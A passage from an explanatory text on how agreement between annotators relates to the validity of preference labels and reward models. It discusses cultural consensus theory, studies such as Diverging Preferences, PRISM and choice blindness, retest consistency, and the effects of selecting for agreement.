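So far, the targets have mostly been things that a whole panel could get wrong, such as whether a summary matches its article. But the only way to learn what probability English speakers associate with "seldom" is to find out how they use the word. *The Interval Consensus Model* gives this as a case in which the correct answer may depend on the group. What typical readers find offensive is similar, and agreement between readers is part of what makes that answer correct.

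Anthropologists have a formal method for such questions. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both a group's shared answers and each person's knowledge of them without an answer key. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions independently, and guess whenever they don't know the group's answer. If D₁ and D₂ are the probabilities that two people know it, then:

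2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Three people are enough to solve for how much each one knows. If the three pairs match on 86%, 77% and 74% of questions, the products of their knowledge levels are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and the only positive solution is that the three people know 90%, 80% and 60% of the answers. The method gives more weight to those who know more. An anthropologist could use it to learn which plant a village uses for fevers, but not whether the plant lowers a fever, because the whole village could be wrong about that.

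Agreement can establish validity when the target is the judgement of the population from which the annotators are drawn. If the target is the share of readers who would find a phrase offensive, and the annotators are a random sample of those readers judging as they normally would, the true score and the target are the same. The validity coefficient then equals the square root of the reliability, so either can be calculated from the other. A shared cue, such as how a word sounds, is not a source of error here, because the target includes readers who take offence for any reason.

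The exception depends on having the right panel. Suppose that 80% of a country's readers belong to group A, in which 10% find a phrase offensive, and 20% belong to group B, in which 90% do:

| Panel | Find the phrase offensive | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 10% | 82% |
| Group B only | 90% | 82% |
| Random sample of the country | 26% | 62% |

Annotators within each of the first two panels agree with each other equally well, but the two panels reach opposite verdicts. The random sample has the lowest agreement, but it is the only one that correctly estimates how the country's readers would respond. A developer who wants to avoid offending group B would need to see that group's answers separately.

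*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) cites research that found such differences between religious groups in what they considered offensive, and criticises several benchmarks of social norms for treating majority votes as correct answers. The anthropologists' method assumes that everyone on the panel shares one set of answers. It checks this by measuring the strength of each independent pattern in who agrees with whom. According to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, if the strongest pattern is less than three times as strong as the next, the panel probably contains more than one "correct" answer. A panel drawn entirely from group A could easily pass this check, because it contains nobody from group B to disagree.

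## Low agreement produced by real differences in preference

Two annotators can read both responses carefully, understand the question the same way and still choose differently because they like different things. Their labels then disagree, even though each accurately records what that annotator prefers.

### Two populations with the same agreement rate

Suppose a developer asks many people to choose between answers A and B, and 60% of them choose A. Two different populations could give this result. In population 1, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In population 2, nobody has a fixed preference, and each person randomly picks A 60% of the time.

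| | Population 1 (fixed tastes) | Population 2 (random choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring A | 60% | 60% |
| Two people agree | 52% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same person gives the same answer again | 100% | 52% |

Agreement is 52% in both populations, as it was for the households voting on the river programme, and kappa is 0.04 if the dataset is full of such pairs in shuffled order. A kappa this low would make both sets of labels look almost worthless. That is about right for population 2, where a single label reveals very little, but in population 1 every label is a valid record of one person's preference. The majority label there, A, is misleading because it is wrong for 40% of people.

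The best product also differs between the two populations. The majority answer, A, predicts a person's next answer 60% of the time in both. The person's own earlier answer predicts it every time in population 1 but only 52% of the time in population 2. A developer who gave each user what they had chosen before would therefore serve population 1 perfectly, but would do slightly better in population 2 by giving everyone A.

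Agreement between people is the same in both cases. Test-retest agreement distinguishes them, and it is the relevant measure when the target is each person's own preference.

### Why annotators disagreed in two real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* studies the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four annotators compared each pair of responses in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treats the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

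The researchers counted a pair as "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by apparent cause. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes:

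| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
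| Refusal because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref pair, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could easily disagree about which is better. The Compar:IA votes discussed earlier showed a small average preference for longer answers, but many people could still have strong preferences in opposite directions that mostly cancel out in the average.

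The researchers conclude that individual taste explains most disagreements and annotators' mistakes explain few. That is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators. Three of the researchers sorted 50 new examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. But three people who see a long answer next to a short one may all assume that length was the reason, and the responses don't show whether an annotator misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button. With only 50 examples per dataset, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points.

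The row for errors covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators may have missed and others may have thought unimportant. The study did not measure how often annotators made mistakes, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper in favour of preserving differences between annotators, cites it as evidence that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The analysis also compares different annotators with one another, and never the same annotator with themselves, so it can't establish how much these datasets resemble population 1 and how much they resemble population 2.

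### Reward models that take a side

A reward model should ideally reflect a split between annotators, whatever its cause. The researchers trained several reward models on the two datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. One learned to predict the merged HelpSteer2 scores. On new pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points. The gap was still 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, but only 0.86 where most annotators had called the pair a tie.

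Part of the problem is that merging votes into a majority label hides the split, but models trained on all the votes were no better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Better training also can't remove the limit of an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single number. A gap of zero between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

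To get around this limit, the researchers trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model gives each response an average score and a variance. A difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' scores counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a strong one. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the annotators' votes.

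Two responses can have the same average score even when people disagree about which is better. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts a tie about 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts a tie 20% of the time and a strong preference 45% of the time, with the strong preferences split evenly between the two responses.

The researchers measured how often each model rated a pair that strongly divided annotators as more divisive than another pair. Guessing would score 50%, and ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. The version with averages and variances scored 61.5% on MultiPref and matched annotators' choices about as often as an ordinary model did (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 64.8%, but was slightly less accurate.

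This is a modest improvement, because a distributional model still learns only how widely votes will spread. Populations 1 and 2 would produce the same votes, so the model would learn the same spread from both.

AI judges also tend to pick a winner, even when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that the researchers tested named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. This tendency can penalise a model for a reasonable policy, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. In WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the researchers found six ambiguous requests on which one model had asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

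### What a second answer adds

Economists have long studied choices that seem partly random. In a random utility model, each option has a value to the person plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such model. The random part might come from a person's own inconsistency, or from differences between people that the researcher can't observe. If each person answers only once, the two explanations fit the data equally well.

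Apesteguia and Ballester (2022), in *A measure of behavioral heterogeneity*, split disagreement into a part within people and a part between them. They explain that the difference matters for policy because economists can use their standard tools to weigh one person's gain against another's loss when people have stable but different tastes. If a person's own choices vary, it is less clear which of them reveals what is good for that person.

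A second answer from the same people makes it possible to measure the two parts. Write p for the probability that a particular person picks A, and P for the average of p across everyone. Then:

chance that one person gives the same answer twice = average of p² + (1 − p)²

chance that two people give the same answer = P² + (1 − P)²

difference between them = 2 × variance of p

The variance of p, a person's probability of picking A, is zero if p is the same for everyone, and it grows as people's lasting preferences become more different. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove an equivalent result for preference labels in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* If we subtract the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with one another, the remainder is the disagreement due to lasting differences.

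Here are the first two populations again, along with two more that also give A 60% of the votes:

| Population | One person answers the same way twice | Two people agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 100% | 52% | 48 points |
| 2. Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| 3. Half pick A 90% of the time and half pick it 30% of the time | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
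| 4. 20% always pick A, and 80% see no difference and toss a coin | 60% | 52% | 8 points |

Real annotators are probably most like population 3, whose preferences differ from person to person and are not perfectly stable. Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* reports that people in experiments reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether the trials are minutes or days apart.

In population 4, nobody prefers B, but it receives 40% of the votes because the annotators have to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated answers alone can't reveal how many people have no preference, and that annotators need a way to say they have none. If a forced choice comes out 60 to 40, anywhere from zero to 80% of the answers could be from people with no preference. Lv and colleagues gave their experts no option for a tie, so some of the disagreement about research reports may have come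 from experts who thought the two reports were equally good.

Saravanan and colleagues then simulated three situations with identical vote shares. In the first, the developer should average out noise; in the second, tailor responses to each user; and in the third, ask annotators for more information. All three could be reliably identified only from labels that included both repeated answers and a "no preference" option. The simulated data matched the researchers' assumptions, so real annotators may be harder to classify.

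### Strong tastes and careful annotators

Repeated answers leave one ambiguity in place. Suppose that, when one response is more accurate than the other by a certain amount, Ana picks it 88% of the time and Ben picks it 73% of the time. Ana may care twice as much about accuracy as Ben. Or they may care equally, and Ben may be less careful. A standard choice model writes the probability as:

P(picks the more accurate response) = logistic(α × β × lead in accuracy)

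Here β is how much the annotator cares about accuracy, and α is how consistently they act on their preferences. Ana's product α × β is twice Ben's, but any α and β with the same product predict the same choices, so the choices alone can't separate them. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this problem remains when researchers observe several choices from each person. In their view, studies that seemed to have separated α from β had only fitted more flexible distributions to the data.

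We can infer the relative importance of different features to an annotator from several of their choices. If Ana gives accuracy twice as much weight as brevity and Ben does the reverse, they have different tastes, however careful each is. But if all of Ben's weights are half of Ana's, it is unclear whether he has weaker preferences or is less careful.

Fosgerau and Nielsen (2010) are more optimistic. In *Deconvoluting preferences and errors*, they prove that researchers can estimate how preferences vary separately from how errors vary if each person accepts or refuses at least two offers, such as a good at different prices. They assume that each person's underlying preference stays the same from one offer to the next, while the error is new each time.

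These results are compatible because Fosgerau and Nielsen assume that everyone's errors follow the same distribution, while Hess and Rose allow some people to be more erratic than others. The second assumption seems more realistic for annotation, where some people read every line and others skim.

### What data would support learning different preferences

Pooled labels are enough to estimate one thing, which is the share of people who would choose each response over another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats these shares as what preference learning aims to recover, and adds that a Bradley-Terry model can't always represent them. The shares also don't show which response is best for people on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common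 types of reader, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reader 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each reader follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against either of the others. With enough pooled labels, standard training will rank it first, although readers value it least on average. It wins because two of the three types of reader slightly prefer it, and a vote doesn't record how strongly the third type disagrees.

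Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average value from anonymous labels, however many there are. A minimal improvement is to record which labels came from the same person. With pairs of linked labels, developers can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct the training for that variation.

Shirali and colleagues learn the average preference exactly by collecting a label from every type of reader on every pair and training only on the pairs where all the types agree. This differs from the usual practice of dropping contested items because it requires one reader of each type. In the example, the three readers would all choose the same summary, short or medium, only 9% of the time. In 73% of those cases they would choose the short one, which matches the average preference. Shirali and colleagues also tested the method with simulated users who preferred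 long, short or medium-length texts. The resulting reward model ranked responses in line with the average preference in 93.9% of tests, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite an earlier proof that one comparison per user is too few to rank models when users' preferences differ, even with an unlimited number of users. They find that each time the gap in quality between models halves, their best methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats per user and task, while the number needed by a simpler method roughly quadruples. Public voting sites collect far fewer repeats than this from each person. Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 held about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those were not necessarily repeats of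 the same comparison.

Both papers infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. A reader who picks the long summary over the short one 98% of the time counts as caring more than one who picks it 73% of the time. But Hess and Rose's argument implies that the first reader may just be more careful. An "average preference" estimated this way gives extra weight to consistent annotators. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question as well as a technical one. For example, a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

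Developers who can't ask for repeated answers could use information about who the annotators are. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that removes apparent noise but keeps systematic differences between groups of annotators. On synthetic data, it recovered the correct answers better than traditional ways of merging labels. Its success with real labels would depend on how annotators are grouped. If two annotators of the same age and background differ over whether they like long answers, a model given only their age and background could treat that difference as noise.

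### When the minority is wrong

A disagreement between annotators can be lasting even when one side is wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a minor burn. Response A says to hold it under cool running water, and response B says to put butter on it, an old home remedy that doctors advise against. If 40% of annotators grew up with the remedy and choose B every time, the figures will be the same as for population 1. Their labels are stable and related to their background, but wrong if the target is sound medical advice.

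Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement in their own work is not always a meaningful difference in values. The same reservation applies to the statistical evidence in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which analysed judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Some pairs of annotators consistently agreed and others consistently differed, which the paper interprets as evidence of legitimate differences in interpretation. The pattern suggests that the disagreement was not random, but two annotators who had misunderstood the instructions in the same way would also consistently agree.

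Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest treating disagreement differently depending on the type of task. If the task is to count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, an annotator who disagrees with the others has probably miscounted. If the task is to identify sexist language, people have to draw on their own experience, so a range of answers is expected. Other tasks fall in between, where guidelines can define the task fairly well but some cases are still ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll warn that even on the most subjective tasks, some disagreement comes from tiredness or unclear instructions.

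Preference labels are hard to place on this scale because one click can reflect several kinds of judgment. An annotator who chooses the shorter of two medical answers may like brevity, have missed a wrong dosage, or both. Stricter guidelines can remove the disagreement but make the labels less valid. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who pushed so hard for coders to agree on levels of violence in television programmes that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

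Evidence about how people read also suggests that some disagreement has little to do with taste. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred 1,000 pairs of responses so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair. Annotators often skipped the later parts of responses, so someone who read to the end could have seen a mistake that the others never reached. Annotators agreed less on pairs they spent longer reading or moved around in more, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty. The responses in those pairs may also have been more evenly matched, so slow reading did not necessarily cause the disagreement.

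One item in their data concerns a request for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other listed some condiments and added that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. One annotator chose the mayonnaise response as more helpful, after spending a relatively long time on that odd phrase. The annotator may have found it funny, misread the other response or clicked on the wrong one. If another annotator had chosen the marinade response, the labels would have recorded the same disagreement whichever explanation was true.

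## Answers without a settled preference behind them

The annotator who chose the mayonnaise response may have had no preference between the answers before being asked, and picked one because the page required a choice. If so, the label is neither a shared mistake nor a sign of different taste.

### No opinion, or one made on the spot

Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people were asked the same question months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no stable opinion. People answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results can change sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

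The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score when rating each separately. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Constructed answers can still be orderly, as were the prices people set for listening to unpleasant sounds, even though those prices depended on an arbitrary starting figure.

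Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to annotation and distinguish four types of response:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | What they suggest doing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
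| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

The types need different treatment but can look alike in the data. If an annotator chooses A on 75% of occasions, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may be a weak preference worth training on. But an annotator who favours whichever response is on the left could produce the same 75% if A was on the left that often, and the labels would then reflect the page layout. The random choosers in the earlier 60-to-40 example could belong to any of the first three types.

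### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in a real dataset called PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show people the number.

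Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, and only 44 had identical responses from the same model. The rate was much higher in the paper's robustness check, at 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, but that wider pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

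In the most striking of the 44 cases, someone typed "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers read all 44 cases and sorted them by type:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
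| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A model repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model agrees with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

These percentages do not describe preference labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases because their scores differed, and they do not report how many identical exchanges received matching scores. The sample also contains many greetings and thanks, probably because models repeat themselves word for word mainly in short, routine replies. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, the judgments that worry the researchers most.

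The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' own judgment. They usually called a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference someone might have about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, but this follows closely from the rule. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

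Some of the differences may come from the slider. Kirk and colleagues found a spike in scores at 50, which they attribute to people not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, have a score of exactly 50.

Annotators may have rated both copies in some pairs at the same time. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model side by side. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanks the model for its advice, and the model's reply mentions "useful tips on better investing your money". The annotator scored this reply 100 and 50. A model would rarely write that sentence in two separate conversations, so the two copies probably appeared on one screen. Someone who saw two identical replies might push one slider to the top and ignore the other, in which case we couldn't tell from the scores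 whether their opinion had changed.

One person in PRISM gave the same greeting both 10 and 100, which an unmoved slider cannot explain. The PRISM cases are evidence that some answers have no settled preference behind them, but they are weaker evidence that such answers are common.

### Similar prompts, different harm ratings

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged that three of them made the same request in different words. In 47 of 281 comparisons on those three pairs (16.7%), the same person gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart.

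| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. These ratings are inconsistent only if the prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The prompts' average ratings differ by 15 points, which suggests that people saw a difference. They may well have been right, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two.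 If both reactor prompts came from the same original, the model wrote them to differ in harm.

The app prompts are better evidence of instability because their average ratings are almost the same. Even so, one describes a security researcher who will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Some people may find the first more reassuring and others may see no difference, so part of the 22.2% could reflect real opinions about the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with reworded prompts, and two of the 15 participants (about 13%) scored equivalent prompts at least 15 points apart.

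### Would removing inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they grouped prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for the same number of randomly chosen prompts

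A low ratio of within-theme variance to overall variance in an annotator's ratings means that the person rates prompts within a theme more alike than prompts in general. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts.

To see how this affects verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

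The choice of prompts probably raised even the lower figure. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of their 11 harm levels, and small changes in who votes can easily reverse a verdict close to the cut-off.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency, because the prompts within a theme range from mild to dangerous. Suppose Carla gives 100 to every prompt that touches on a harm theme and 0 to the 20% that touch on none. Her ratings never vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0, the best possible. Tom weighs each prompt separately, and his ratings vary as much within a theme as overall, so his ratio is about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio like his as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

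Carla's average rating is 80. A few people like her would create a link between consistency and high harm ratings, even if everyone would repeat their answers exactly. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for someone who rates everything between 90 and 100, because their ratio is near 1. It does not correct for someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful but makes exceptions for plainly harmless prompts.

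There is also no evidence that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Li and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the same ratings to differences between people. For example, annotators with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings. Removing the more permissive half of annotators could remove a point of view along with any noise.

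### Choices that annotators failed to recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether people know what they chose. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to explain why. Four of those ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected.

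Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

AI models classified the explanations according to which response they described, and Wu checked the results:

| Explanation on a swapped page | Number of 200 |
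|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Described the swapped response | 42 |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 |

One participant chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised the second answer's "specific and accurate information".

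The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses and the dataset records the original click. Wu also never asked people to choose again, so the experiment does not show how many would have changed their minds. Far more explanations described the original choice than the swapped one, which suggests that many people remembered something about what they had preferred.

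Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Only a written objection counted as detection, and nine people who had not objected in writing later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. The swapped page showed a single response, whereas professional annotation pages often show both. Some swaps may have been hard to spot because Wu's selection rule allowed pairs that shared most of their wording.

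The result casts more doubt on annotators' written reasons than on their labels. Lv and colleagues asked their experts for reasons to audit their choices. In Wu's experiment, explanations on swapped pages were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that an annotator had a settled preference, or even gave the real reason for the choice.

Wu also tested how easily a developer would notice labels with no preference behind them. When he reversed 10% of the training labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. An annotator with no preference would pick the "wrong" response about half the time, so reversing 10% of the labels is roughly equivalent to having 20% of them chosen at random. When he reversed 50%, the training labels contained no information about preference, yet the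 model still tended to score longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

### Asking again three days later

The simplest way to test whether an answer reflects a settled preference is to repeat the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer used stored information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons.

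| Original choice | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 57% and 79%, and it is less certain still because only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. But the researchers had selected pairs with large differences, which should have made a stable choice easier.

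If we ignore ties, a rate of 68% fits two different accounts of these participants. Each person might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the first case, every label carries some information about the person's preference, but in the second, most labels carry none. Two answers per pair cannot distinguish these accounts, but several more repetitions could.

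A retest rate of 68% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.36 if the two kinds of answer are equally popular. The validity coefficient of a single label could then be at most 0.60, even as a measure of the user's own lasting preference.

Consistency can also be low within a single session. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, who talked with four models at a time and then both ranked and rated them. The two methods gave the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants were judging the same conversations minutes apart, although this is not a retest because ranking and rating are different tasks.

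Participants' general wishes for AI behaviour looked steadier. When shown the description of good AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92.0% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, Wu's participants readily defended choices they wrongly believed were their own. Asking people to write a new description before seeing the old one would have been a stricter test.

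Some judgments about text are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Staying within one point is a lenient standard, because a one-point change on the memory study's scale could turn a slight preference into a tie. The annotators agreed much less with one another than with their own earlier ratings (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373 for overall similarity).

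### What a consistency check can miss

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest rewording some items, changing the order of the responses, checking whether an annotator takes a similar position on related items, and offering an "unsure" option.

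These checks would help developers find labels without a settled preference behind them, but they are a rough way to screen individual annotators. The researchers suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, someone who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. A less accurate annotator can also score higher, because someone who misses a factual error twice looks more consistent than someone who misses it the first time and catches it the second.

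Repeating, rewording and reordering items, and comparing related ones, all check an annotator's answers against their other answers. These checks therefore also measure reliability, but within one person. Suppose an annotator misreads the PluriHarms scale and thinks 100 means harmless. They would rate a dangerous prompt 5 today and 5 next week, however it was worded and wherever it appeared, and they would rate other dangerous prompts near 5 as well. They would pass every consistency check even though their ratings were all wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is not sufficient for validity.

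To catch the reversed scale, the researchers would have to judge for themselves which prompts are worse. They did this for the four PluriHarms pairs that they considered similar but not equivalent. In 31 of 392 comparisons, the annotator's rating was more than 15 points higher for the prompt that the researchers considered less harmful.

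## What happens when developers select for agreement

Developers can raise agreement by choosing easier pairs, hiring annotators who share their judgment, tightening the guidelines, asking annotators to discuss their differences, or deleting the pairs annotators still disagree on. Any of these steps can make labels more valid, but it can also raise agreement just as much without doing so.

### Easier pairs and like-minded annotators

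An early OpenAI project shows how much agreement depends on the choice of pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model. Paid labelers made most of the comparisons, but the researchers also judged some pairs themselves:

| What the researchers compared | How often they agreed with one another |
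|---|---|
| Two summaries by the same trained model | about 65% |
| A summary by a less trained model and one by the post's author | about 80% |
| Pairs they had discussed with one another | about 95% |

The same team judged the first two kinds of pair, so the 15-point gap probably comes from the pairs themselves. A developer could fill a dataset with the easier kind and report higher agreement without the annotators judging any better. The labels on those pairs may well be correct, but they provide little evidence about how to rank answers of similar quality, which a developer needs to do when having a model write several answers and rewarding the best one.

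Selecting pairs can make a test easier in the same way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs in which participants had called one answer "much better", because people repeated those choices more consistently. Its scores don't measure how well a model predicts slight preferences.

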